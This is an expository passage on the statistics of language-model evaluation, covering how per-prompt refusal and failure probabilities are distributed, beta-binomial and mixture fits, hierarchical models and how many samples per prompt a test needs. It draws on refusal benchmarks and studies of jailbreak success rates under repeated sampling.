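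In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how scores on four ordinary benchmarks change when prompts are weighted differently. They grouped prompts on which models tended to succeed or fail together, then varied how much each group counted, and they also tried random weights. Scores shifted by as much as 10%, and some models moved five places in a ranking of 14. The results show that rankings can change substantially with the weights. They don't show how far any published refusal rate is from the rate in actual use, because the weights were hypothetical and the benchmarks covered skills such as answering questions and summarizing news.

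Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so their failure rates can differ greatly from the rate across all conversations. If a model fails on 10% of harmful requests, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, then about one conversation in 10,000 includes a failure, assuming that users' harmful requests resemble those in the test.

### What the average gets right

The average failure rate, μ, is the right summary for predicting the total number of failures when the test prompts match actual use and users send each prompt once. If users send 10,000 prompts, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × μ, regardless of how polarized the per-prompt probabilities are.

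Repeating prompts doesn't change the expected total for a given number of tries, but it makes the actual total less predictable. For M randomly drawn prompts with k tries each, the variance of the total is

M × k × μ(1−μ) × [1 + (k−1) × between-prompt share].

Drawing 100 prompts from a set and trying each one ten times gives an expected total of 100 failures for all three sets. The standard deviation of that total is about 9.5 for set A, 22 for set B and 30 for set C. It is largest for set C because each extra always-failing prompt drawn adds ten failures.

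Whether the total number of failures is the right thing to predict depends on the kind of harm. Each needless refusal wastes a user's time, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of refusals. But if a single reply gives someone all the dangerous information they need, further failures on the same prompt add little harm, so the chance of at least one failure is a better measure.

The average can also predict the chance of at least one failure when every θ is far below 1/k. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that a prompt's chance of at least one success in k tries lies between kθe^(−kθ) and kθ. The same limits apply to failures. When kθ is at most 0.1 for every prompt, the average chance of at least one failure is within 10% of kμ, regardless of how θ varies across prompts.

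A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that every prompt has a low failure probability. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million failure probability, trying a randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least one failure. If one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, the average is the same, but the chance of seeing a failure is still one in a million after 1,000 tries.

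## Fitting a distribution of prompt probabilities

Five or ten replies give only a rough estimate of one prompt's θ, but five replies to each of hundreds of prompts can reveal a good deal about how θ is distributed. The usual method assumes a family of distributions, finds the member that best fits the counts, and uses it as the prior when estimating each prompt's θ. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data instead of being guessed beforehand. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) describes the fact that parallel experiments "carry within themselves their own Bayesian priors" as one of the few big surprises in statistics.

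### The likelihood of the counts

The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's θ comes from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the prompt's n replies are independent. For a known θ, the chance of exactly r refusals is C(n, r) × θ^r × (1−θ)^(n−r), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose which r replies are refusals. Since θ is unknown, we average this over the Beta distribution. Multiplying the Beta curve by θ^r × (1−θ)^(n−r) just raises its two exponents, so the average is a ratio of two areas of the kind used earlier for the product formulas:

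P(r) = C(n, r) × Z(a+r, b+n−r) / Z(a, b).

The log-likelihood of a whole test is the sum of ln P(r) over its prompts. The maximum-likelihood fit is the pair of values a and b that maximizes this sum. No formula gives a and b directly, but a computer finds them in about a second. Prompts may have different numbers of replies, because each prompt's term in the sum uses its own n.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, advise against the shortcut of calculating r/n for each prompt and fitting a Beta curve to those fractions, because it treats noisy fractions as exact. The shortcut fails altogether on polarized data, because many prompts have a fraction of exactly 0 or 1, and the logarithms in the Beta likelihood are infinite at those values.

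### A worked example

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models would write misleading arguments on request, such as a personal attack instead of a reply to someone's point. It combined 80 claims with 15 templates to make 1,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time. The table compares how its refusals were spread across prompts with the numbers expected under the best-fitting Beta distribution.

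| Refusals out of 5 | Prompts | Expected under the fitted Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 529 | 529 |
| 1 | 22 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 46 | 27 |
| 5 | 581 | 582 |

A hand calculation comes close to the fit. If a prompt has one or four refusals, two of its five replies picked at random disagree 40% of the time. With two or three refusals, they disagree 60% of the time. Averaged over all 1,200 prompts, they disagree 3.4% of the time. Two samples from a prompt with refusal probability θ disagree with probability 2θ(1−θ), so the sampling part of the variance, E[θ(1−θ)], is about 0.017. The total variance is 0.528 × 0.472 = 0.249, so the between-prompt share is 0.93.

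For a Beta distribution, the share equals 1/(a+b+1), so a+b is about 0.07. Dividing this sum in proportion to the average refusal rate gives a = 0.038 and b = 0.034. The maximum-likelihood fit, which uses the full counts, gives similar values of a = 0.041 and b = 0.037. GPT-5.5's refusals on this test are more polarized than Larsen's data, for which the share was at least three quarters.

### How the group informs each prompt

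Once we have a and b, the fitted Beta serves as the prior for every prompt, in place of the fixed prior that Longjohn and colleagues used. The posterior for a prompt with r refusals in n replies, a Beta with parameters a+r and b+n−r, has the mean

(a + r) / (a + b + n),

which is a weighted average of the prompt's own rate r/n and the group's average a/(a+b). The group's average has weight (a+b)/(a+b+n), so it counts for as much as a+b extra replies.

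In Kanke's data, a+b is less than a tenth of one reply. A prompt with four refusals in five gets an estimate of 79.6% instead of 80%, a prompt with five gets 99.3%, and a prompt with none gets 0.8%. The estimates move so little toward the group's average because few prompts have refusal rates near it. In a group with the same average but a between-prompt share of 15%, about the figure for the four company names in the insider-trading scenario, a+b would be about 5.7. Five refusals in five would then give an estimate of 75%.

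The same five refusals therefore support very different conclusions in the two groups. With the parameters fitted to Kanke's data, a prompt that got five refusals has about a 96% chance of having a θ above 0.95. Five replies alone could not justify that much confidence. The rest comes from the other 1,199 prompts, few of which gave mixed results, and from the assumption that the θs of all the prompts follow a Beta distribution.

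### Where a single Beta fails

This assumption is strong. A Beta density can have two peaks only at zero and one, so it can't combine a peak at zero with a hump around 0.9. It also gives no probability to θ being exactly zero or one, however steeply it rises there. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* warns that modeling the hidden distribution relies more heavily on such assumptions than modeling the observed counts does.

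The Beta distribution fitted to Kanke's counts matches the two ends almost perfectly, but it predicts 27 prompts with four refusals where there were 46, and 18 prompts with two refusals where there were eight. If the model were right and the prompts were independent, a mismatch this large would occur about once in 10,000 tests. A likely source of the mismatch is a pair of templates that GPT-5.5 refused about 90% of the time. Together they cover 160 prompts, and a prompt with a θ of 0.9 gets exactly four refusals in five about a third of the time.

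*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a two-peaked distribution of success probabilities that a single beta distribution could not fit, even with a point mass added at zero.

### Adding a lump at zero

The zero-inflated version supposes that a fraction π of prompts have a θ of exactly zero and that the rest follow a Beta distribution. The counts then have probabilities

P(0) = π + (1−π) × P_Beta(0)

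P(r) = (1−π) × P_Beta(r), for r of 1 or more,

where P_Beta is the beta-binomial formula. *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) gives the formal definition, with a matching version for a lump at one. For polarized refusals it may make sense to add both.

The lump at zero matters most for predictions about many tries. Under a plain Beta, every prompt shows the behavior given enough tries, but with a lump, the share of prompts that have shown it levels off at 1−π, where π is the share of prompts in the lump.

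The zero-inflated model, fitted to Kanke's counts, puts about 42% of the prompts in the lump at zero. The rest follow a Beta with a = 0.61 and b = 0.06, which is concentrated near one. Both models reproduce the count of 529 prompts without refusals. But the plain Beta predicts that 35% of prompts would still have no refusal after 1,000 replies each, while the zero-inflated model predicts 42%. Five replies per prompt can't show which is right, because they would almost never include a refusal whether θ is zero or one in 10,000.

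*Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021) tested on simulated data whether such a model can tell which zeros belong to the lump. The model did much better than random guessing, but it had an extra variable that predicted membership in the lump and a prior centered on the true value of one parameter. With only counts, every prompt without a refusal gets the same probability of belonging to the lump, about 96% in Kanke's data.

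### Several Betas, and how many to use

A mixture of Beta distributions is more flexible. With H components, each having its own parameters and a weight w, the chance of r refusals is

P(r) = w₁P₁(r) + w₂P₂(r) + … + w_H P_H(r).

One component might describe prompts the model nearly always refuses, and another might describe prompts it refuses about half the time. Each component has two parameters, and the weights must add up to one, so a mixture of H components has 3H−1 free parameters.

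Extra components never make the best fit worse, so fit alone can't determine H. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a price for each parameter:

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + (number of parameters) × ln(number of prompts).

The best model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 1,200 prompts, each parameter adds 7.1 points to the BIC. For Kanke's data, including the lump at zero adds one parameter and lowers the first term by about 7.5 points, so the BIC falls by less than half a point. A second Beta adds three parameters, which raise the BIC by 21.3 points, but even a perfect fit would lower the first term by only 20.6.

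The three models' BIC scores differ by a point or less, which is too little to choose between them, although the plain Beta clearly doesn't fit part of the pattern. More replies per prompt would help distinguish the models, since five replies per prompt can identify at most five parameters.

### Predicting 60 tries from five

Tironi and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether such fits are predictive. They used existing data from 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 tries per task. They fitted mixtures of up to four Betas to the first few tries, using BIC to choose the number of components, and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 tries.

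The direct alternative uses each task's observed success rate as its θ, which works badly over long runs. A task with a θ of 0.95 has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in five. If it does, the direct method predicts that it will succeed in all 60 tries, when the true chance of that is under 5%. The fitted distribution avoids this error by allowing for tasks whose θ is high but below 1.

Tironi and colleagues used five tries per task to predict the chance that all 60 tries succeed. They also predicted the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of tries from 1 to 60. The table gives the mean error over both predictions, in percentage points.

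| Benchmarks | Groups | Tasks per group | Direct error | Mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, first collection | 80 | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Mathematics contests, second collection | 20 | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level questions | 4 | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The mixture was more accurate in at least 95% of the groups in each collection. The error on the graduate-level questions was very low, probably in large part because there were 3,600 tasks, though the models and the difficulty also differed.

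When the data already contained as many tries as the prediction required, an unbiased direct method beat the mixture in every comparison, and on the mathematics contests even the crude direct estimate did. To estimate the chance that ten tries all succeed, for example, the unbiased method takes every set of ten recorded tries and calculates the fraction that contain only successes. For the second quantity in the table, the crude estimate became as accurate as the mixture at about 40 tries per task. For the chance that all 60 tries succeed, ten tries with the mixture gave about the same accuracy as 30 without it.

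The intervals around the predictions were reliable but wide. In one contest with 30 tasks, they contained the 80-try estimate for all 20 models, but they typically spanned 25 to 30 points. Most benchmarks of agent misbehavior have similarly few scenarios.

BIC selected a single Beta in 95% of the fits, including every fit to the graduate-level questions with five tries, so most of the gain came from the plain beta-binomial model rather than from mixtures. All the tasks were reasoning problems, and refusals may be harder to predict because small errors in the fitted distribution's shape near zero and one have large effects over many tries.

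Tironi and colleagues also applied the method to prompt wordings, treating each template as having its own accuracy. They estimated the distribution of accuracy across 100 templates from 300 answers per data set on a knowledge benchmark, with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for an established method using the same answers. A third method that also used features of the text did better on a second benchmark, and on the first with at least 900 answers.

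### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues tested a single Beta distribution on harmful requests. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and 12 combinations of two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini), three automated ways of generating adversarial prompts and two judges. With 10,000 tries per request, they could measure the share of requests that would produce at least one harmful reply in 1,000 tries. They then tried to predict that share from 100 tries per request.

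Their best method uses the fitted Beta only for its behavior near zero. By the power law derived earlier, the share of requests without a harmful reply falls roughly as k^(−a) over k tries. If S₁₀₀ is the measured share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 100 tries, the prediction is

S₁₀₀₀ = 1 − (1 − S₁₀₀) × (100/1000)^a.

Starting from a measured value limits the error if the Beta's overall shape is wrong. In one combination with GPT-4.1 mini, a was about 0.16, so 69% of the requests that had produced nothing harmful so far should still have produced nothing harmful after ten times as many tries. The predicted share of all requests that would produce something harmful was 74.3%, and the measured share was 75.2%. Predicting directly from each request's observed success rate gave 63.4%.

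The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the direct method. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 1.25 and 1.8 points, which would also be large improvements, but 1.66 is the figure that agrees with the 12 published errors. That figure is for estimates averaged over five runs, so a single run would usually be somewhat further from the true value.

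In nine of the 12 combinations, the method still made the more dangerous error of underestimating the share of requests with a harmful reply, by as much as six points.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether a Beta distribution fitted their counts. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the failures to too many requests with success rates near zero or one, a pattern common in refusal data.

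Their θ describes a request and a way of generating prompts, since each try could use a new wording. Averaging over wordings can hide polarization. If a request always succeeds under one wording in five and never under the rest, its θ is 0.2, even though each exact prompt has a success probability of 0 or 1. This may be why eight of the 12 fitted curves peak only at zero. A distribution that fits these averages well isn't guaranteed to fit the probabilities of exact prompts.

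### Phrasings within requests

The models so far treat every prompt as a separate draw from one distribution. When a test has several phrasings of each request, a hierarchical logistic model can keep the two levels apart. It works with log-odds and writes, for phrasing j of request i,

ln[θᵢⱼ / (1 − θᵢⱼ)] = c + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ.

Here c is the overall level, uᵢ is the request's deviation from that level, and vᵢⱼ is the phrasing's deviation from its request's level. The u and v values come from separate normal distributions with standard deviations σ_u and σ_v.

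Fitting the model estimates both standard deviations along with every u and v. It also pulls each phrasing's estimate toward its request's estimate, and each request's estimate toward the overall level. A phrasing that drew five refusals in five tries therefore gets a higher estimate when the request's other phrasings also drew refusals than when they didn't.

Suppose c is zero and a request has a log-odds of 3, or a θ of 95%. If σ_u is 3 and σ_v is 1, most of its phrasings will have a θ between 88% and 98%, so testing one is informative about the others. If σ_u is 1 and σ_v is 3, the range is 50% to 99.8%. A fit that ignores requests can't distinguish the two cases.

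*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, which can nest replies within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average is 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate is about midway between the two domains' scores. The plain average is the right figure for a random question from the pool, although Luettgau and colleagues regard it as an overestimate. Their estimate is closer to the right figure for a random domain, so anyone using a hierarchical model still has to decide which average matters.

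*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. The hierarchical models' estimates of how reasoning effort affects an agent's performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. Hierarchical models remain rare in AI testing, according to the paper.

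Several variations suit data on refusals. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) lets the spread between requests vary between conditions, such as different text lengths. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) combines a Beta distribution with a separate prediction for each question, so the model pulls each estimate toward that prediction instead of a common average.

The levels in a statistical model must match the question it is used to answer. In *RefusalBench*, prompt identity explained only 2.2% of the variance in refusals. This is compatible with the evidence for polarization, because the figure pools many language models with very different refusal rates and counts differences between prompts only where they are consistent across models. If one model always refuses a prompt and another never does, their effects on the estimate for that prompt largely cancel. Measuring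 how polarized each model is would require a separate term for every combination of model and prompt.

### When nobody has labeled the requests

Many test collections contain near-duplicate prompts but don't record which ones belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups them automatically. Software converts each prompt to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and prompts with similar lists form a cluster. Because the number of clusters is uncertain, the method averages over many possible counts, giving more weight to those that explain the results better.

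This method was tried on four sets of security tests with two small, old models, using 25 replies per prompt. Prediction errors fell by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, which makes results look more certain than they are.

The fit to Kanke's data has the same problem. It treats the 1,200 prompts as independent draws, but they share 15 templates, and the template largely determines whether GPT-5.5 refuses. The uncertainty in a and b is therefore much larger than it would be with 1,200 independent prompts.

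Unlike the logistic model, the method of Llewellyn and colleagues gives all the prompts in a cluster the same θ. That is reasonable for near-copies that behave alike, but it would fail for the insider-trading scenario. Versions of that scenario that differ only in the firm's name would surely share a cluster, yet Llama 3.3 has very different rates on them. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing differences within clusters as an extension, which seems necessary for refusals and misbehavior.

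### Fitted groups and their causes

A fitted mixture supports only the claim that some prompts have similar values of θ. It doesn't establish that "the prompts the model refuses" and "the prompts it answers" are two natural kinds, although it makes them easy to describe that way.

The distribution can have two peaks even without two kinds of prompt, for example if log-odds follow a single, widely spread normal distribution. A mixture of two Betas might fit such data very well. The number of fitted components also depends on the amount of data. On the graduate-level questions, Tironi and colleagues always got one component with five tries per question, but two or more in 75% of the fits with 35 or more tries, even though the questions and models were the same.

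The sizes of the groups partly reflect the testers' choices. GPT-5.5 refused at least 89% of the time under eight of Kanke's templates and less than 6% of the time under the other seven. Differences between prompts account for 93% of the variance in its outcomes, and nearly all of that (about 92% of the total variance) comes from differences between templates, so the particular claim in a prompt hardly mattered. The two peaks are nearly equal in size because Kanke wrote nearly equal numbers of high-refusal and low-refusal templates. Six templates mentioned a political campaign or an intention to manipulate, and a test with only those six would have produced a single peak near certain refusal.

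Prompts can also fall into the same group for unrelated reasons. In some of its refusals in Kanke's test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the requested tactic didn't apply because the claim wasn't a criticism. A refusal count combines these replies with refusals on ethical grounds. Fitting a curve to the counts can't separate the two kinds, but reading the replies would.

Even a label that perfectly predicts which group a prompt belongs to may not be the cause of the difference between groups. GPT-5.5 refused 89.5% of plain requests for a personal attack, compared with 5.5% or less for the other two tactics. The tactic itself may explain this difference, but only the personal-attack templates named a target, a fictional opponent, and Kanke notes that the name may explain part of it. Asking for the other tactics against the same named opponent would help separate the two explanations.

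*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured the probability that a model gave to a monetary remedy for each of 1,000 complaints. It varied the writer's persona, which of two sets of rewrites supplied the text, and the order of the answer options, in every combination. Among versions of the same complaint, consistent effects of persona explained only 1.6% of the variance in this probability, while differences between the two sets of rewrites explained 47%. With a single set of rewrites, the study could not have detected the variation between sets, and a reader could easily have mistaken its effects for effects of persona.

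## How many samples per prompt reveal the shape

With only a few samples per prompt, almost any set of prompts can look polarized. A prompt with θ = 0.1 shows no failure in five samples 59% of the time, because 0.9^5 is 0.59. Every prompt in set A has that θ, so more than half of them would look safe even though each fails 10% of the time.

The table gives the expected results for the three example sets, with 1,000 prompts in each set and five samples per prompt.

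| Failures out of 5 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 590 | 790 | 900 |
| 1 | 328 | 81 | 0 |
| 2 | 73 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 33 | 0 |
| 4 | under 1 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 | under 1 | 24 | 100 |
| Share with mixed results | 41% | 19% | 0% |

The observed failure rates in set A range from 0% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and all of that spread is sampling noise. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that agent tasks with the same true success probability can have different observed pass rates after a few attempts.

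### Comparing the counts with identical prompts

A simple check is to work out what the counts would look like if every prompt had the same θ. With an overall rate μ and n samples per prompt, identical prompts would give a unanimous result with probability

μ^n + (1−μ)^n.

Kanke's test used five replies per prompt and had a refusal rate of 52.8%. If every prompt had the same probability of refusal, about 77 of the 1,200 results would have been unanimous. The actual number was 1,110, which is too many for sampling noise to explain.

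The check matters most when the overall rate is close to zero or one. If every prompt has a 1% probability of failure, about 95% of prompts will give the same result in all five samples. Finding that level of agreement would therefore not be evidence of polarization.

The variance of the counts gives a more precise comparison. For identical prompts, the number of failures per prompt has variance nμ(1−μ), and differences between prompts multiply this by the same factor as for total failures, 1 + (n−1) × between-prompt share. Dividing the observed variance by nμ(1−μ) and solving for the share gives

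between-prompt share = (ratio − 1) / (n − 1).

With five samples, the expected ratio is 1 for set A, 3 for set B and 5 for set C, which gives the correct shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 1,000 identical prompts, the ratio would rarely fall outside 0.9 to 1.1 by chance, so five samples per prompt are enough to separate these three sets easily. The formula needs at least two samples per prompt, since n − 1 is zero for a single sample.

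### What n samples can identify

Two very different distributions can have the same share. How much more we can learn from the counts depends on the number of samples per prompt.

If a prompt's failure probability is θ, the chance of r failures in n samples is C(n, r) × θ^r × (1−θ)^(n−r), a polynomial in θ of degree n. The expected number of prompts with each failure count therefore depends only on the averages E[θ], E[θ²], ..., E[θ^n], called the first n moments of θ. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the counts reveal these n moments and nothing more, however many prompts the test includes.

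One sample per prompt is enough to estimate only the average θ. Two samples per prompt also give an estimate of E[θ²], and with it the between-prompt share, but they don't determine the shape of the distribution. For example, suppose that in another set, two prompts in 11 have a θ of 0.55 and the rest have a θ of zero. This set and set B both have an average of 0.1 and an E[θ²] of 0.055. With two samples per prompt, both give no failures on 85.5% of prompts, one failure on 9% and two failures on 5.5%, so even testing a million prompts wouldn't help to tell them apart. Yet every prompt in set B would eventually fail if sampled enough times, while 82% of the prompts in the other set never would.

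A third sample does distinguish the two sets. All three samples fail on 3.9% of the prompts in set B and on 3.0% in the other set. But other distributions have the same first three moments as set B, and ruling those out would take a fourth sample.

Singh and Singh describe exceptions in which only one distribution fits the moments, and sets A and C are both examples. A between-prompt share of exactly zero means that every prompt has the same θ, and a share of exactly one means that every θ is 0 or 1. With an unlimited supply of prompts, two samples per prompt would be enough to establish either case.

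The ambiguity is more serious for some questions than for others. Singh and Singh used records of 10,000 tries at each of more than 100 problems, with four combinations of model and benchmark. They asked how precisely an evaluator could estimate the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 tries, given only 16 tries per problem but unlimited problems of the same kind. The highest share consistent with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the combination.

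With 64 tries per problem, the range shrank to about 3% for two models on a mathematics benchmark and almost disappeared for one model on a set of grade-school problems. In the grade-school set, a single problem with a success probability of 0.13% accounted for all the remaining failures. Every other problem had a success probability above 20%, so the counts were enough to isolate the hard one. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the distribution, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand.

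The moments allow a range of answers, and a fitted Beta distribution narrows that range to one by assuming a shape. The successful predictions by Tironi and Feng and their colleagues show that this assumption often works, but the counts used for the fit aren't enough to confirm that it holds for larger numbers of tries.

The overall shape is easier to estimate. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows how to reconstruct a distribution of probabilities from its first n moments with an error of order 1/n. This error is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance that the values of θ would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) that maximum likelihood achieves this order of error, the best possible, when prompts greatly outnumber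 samples per prompt. Doubling the samples per prompt would then roughly halve the error. A histogram of the raw rates improves more slowly for prompts with middling probabilities, where halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

### Which shares the counts can bound

The share of prompts that could ever fail can remain almost completely unknown even when the estimated distribution of failure probabilities has a small average error. Raising a prompt's failure probability θ from zero to one in a million barely changes the distribution, but it adds that prompt to the share that could fail.

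Ye (2026) calculated confidence intervals for several such shares in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. In one example, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. Here θ is the chance of a correct answer, but the same reasoning applies to failures.

The model solved 89% of the problems at least once. If the scoring was correct, each of those problems has a θ above zero, so 89% is a lower bound on the share of problems the model can solve. The upper bound is 100%, because a problem with a θ of one in a million would still go unsolved in all 128 tries 99.99% of the time. More samples can raise the lower bound but can't reduce the upper bound.

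The share of problems with a θ of at least one half is much easier to estimate. Ye's 95% interval for it runs from 57% to 65%. A problem with a θ of 0.3 would almost never produce 64 or more correct answers in 128 tries, so only problems near the threshold are in doubt. Only 5.9% of the problems had between 54 and 74 correct answers, because polarization keeps most prompts away from the threshold. With five tries per problem, a θ of 0.3 would produce a majority of correct answers 16% of the time, so many more problems could be on either side of the threshold.

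Ye also examined a version of the model with further reinforcement learning. The interval for the share of problems it solves more than half the time was 67% to 72%, so it reliably solves more of them than the first model. The interval for the share it can ever solve was 87% to 100%, which overlaps almost entirely with the first model's, so we can't tell from these data whether the extra training changed the set of solvable problems.

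The usual shortcut treats each observed rate as the true θ and then resamples the problems to get an interval. This hides the difference between the two questions. When Ye simulated the shortcut, its intervals missed the true value clearly more often than they should have in 41 of 135 settings. Ye's own intervals are valid for any fixed set of probabilities, but they are conservative. On real data with up to 128 tries, they were wider than those from a competing approximate method.

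### How much repetition can improve an average

Many testers repeat prompts just to get a more precise average. Whether this works depends on which prompts the average should describe, new ones or only those in the test.

For N randomly chosen prompts with n samples each, the variance of the measured average as an estimate for new prompts is

[Var(θ) + E[θ(1−θ)]/n] / N.

More samples shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu point out that even perfect knowledge of every θ in the test would leave uncertainty about unseen tasks. Going from one sample per prompt to infinitely many reduces the variance from [Var(θ) + E[θ(1−θ)]]/N to Var(θ)/N, which multiplies it by exactly the between-prompt share. The width of a confidence interval goes with the square root of the variance, so the most that repetition can take off the width is

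1 − √(between-prompt share).

This is 29% for set B and nothing at all for set C. In set A, repetition can narrow the interval without limit.

Zhou and colleagues measured this limit by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. GPT-4.1, for example, passed all five runs on 47.5% of the problems. If its pass rate on every problem had equaled its average of 59.6%, it would have passed all five on only 7.5%.

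Because so few problems had intermediate success rates, repeating runs averaged out little noise. Even unlimited runs could narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

An average for the same fixed problems has a different variance, E[θ(1−θ)]/(nN), which more samples can reduce toward zero. People often pool all the runs as if they were independent, which gives the wrong interval for both new problems and the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, pooling the 495 runs gives an interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct width is about 18 points for new problems and about 4 for the fixed set. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

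### When to add prompts and when to add samples

If new prompts cost nothing to write, the best way to estimate an average for new prompts is to sample each prompt once and use as many prompts as possible. Good prompts are often expensive, however, particularly agent scenarios. Suppose a new prompt costs c_p and a sample costs c_s, so that a test costs N(c_p + n × c_s). Zhou and colleagues show that the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

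n = √( E[θ(1−θ)]/Var(θ) × c_p/c_s ).

In set B the two parts of the variance are equal, so five samples per prompt is best if writing a prompt takes as many resources as 25 samples. In set C one sample per prompt is always enough to estimate the average. On the programming problems, repeated runs became worthwhile once a problem took more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were ideal when a problem took as many resources as about 88 runs.

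Using somewhat more or fewer runs than the ideal number makes little difference. If problems cost a tenth of what the ratio of 88 implies, five runs would give intervals only 9% wider than the best design, and if they cost ten times as much, 1.3% wider. Zhou and colleagues therefore think the main reason to do a second or third run is to measure the between-prompt share, which can't be measured with one run per problem. In their data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the share on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Five runs only lowered the error to 0.08, because most of the error came from having so few problems.

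Singh and Singh note that prompts and samples per prompt cannot replace each other for estimating the shape of the distribution. Adding prompts gives more precise estimates of the moments that can already be estimated, while adding samples per prompt makes it possible to estimate further moments.

| Goal | Samples needed per prompt | What helps most after that |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate on new prompts | 1 | More prompts |
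| Average rate on a fixed set, with an error bar | 2 | More samples |
| Between-prompt share | 2 | More prompts |
| Chance of at least one failure in k tries | k, unless a fitted model fills the gap | More prompts |
| Share of prompts with θ above one half | Often dozens, fewer if polarized | More samples near the threshold |
| Share of prompts that can ever fail | No number gives an upper bound below 100% while some prompts show no failures | More samples, to raise the lower bound |

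*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, based on how often a smaller sample has the same majority label as all 20 replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched that label on 92.5% of prompts, three replies on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. A single reply matched the majority label of five replies on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

These figures are a poor guide to how many samples are needed to estimate the shape of the distribution. A prompt the model never complies with and one it complies with 20% of the time will usually get the same majority label, but they pose very different risks when a user can retry. The agreement rates are also somewhat too high, because Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same 20 replies that determined the majority, so agreement necessarily reaches 100% when all 20 are used.

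### Choosing the next prompt adaptively

Giving every prompt the same number of samples wastes some samples. If the goal is to count the prompts whose θ exceeds 0.95, a prompt with ten failures and ten successes needs no further testing. Kher and colleagues developed a method that chooses each new sample according to the results so far.

The method places a Beta prior on each prompt's θ, then calculates the posterior probability q that θ exceeds the threshold. The uncertainty about that prompt is q(1−q), which is largest when q is one half and falls to zero as q approaches zero or one. Adding these values across prompts gives the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold.

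The method then calculates the expected reduction in each prompt's uncertainty from one more sample. The sample has two possible outcomes, each with its own updated q. The method weights the two resulting uncertainties by the estimated chance of each outcome and subtracts the weighted average from the current uncertainty. It samples the prompt with the largest expected reduction, updates that prompt's posterior and repeats the calculation.

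For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the prior treats all values of θ as equally likely. A prompt with one success in two tries has a q of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.25. A third try would lower this uncertainty by 0.035, to about 0.215, whether it succeeds or fails. A prompt with three successes in three tries already has a q of 0.94, and another try would reduce its uncertainty by only 0.004 on average. The next sample therefore goes to the prompt with mixed results.

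This "greedy" version uses each posterior's mean as the estimate of θ. A second version, Thompson sampling, draws a random θ from each posterior to encourage exploration, but Kher and colleagues found it slightly less efficient. They compared the greedy version with cycling through the prompts in order, and measured what share of the sampling budget it saved while matching the accuracy that cycling reached with the full budget.

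| Threshold | Web-search questions (GAIA) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Preferred replies (MT-Bench) | Refusals (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 27% | 52% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 40% | 74% | 0% |

In three of the 25 combinations of benchmark and threshold tested, including JailbreakBench at 0.9, the greedy version never reached and held that accuracy.

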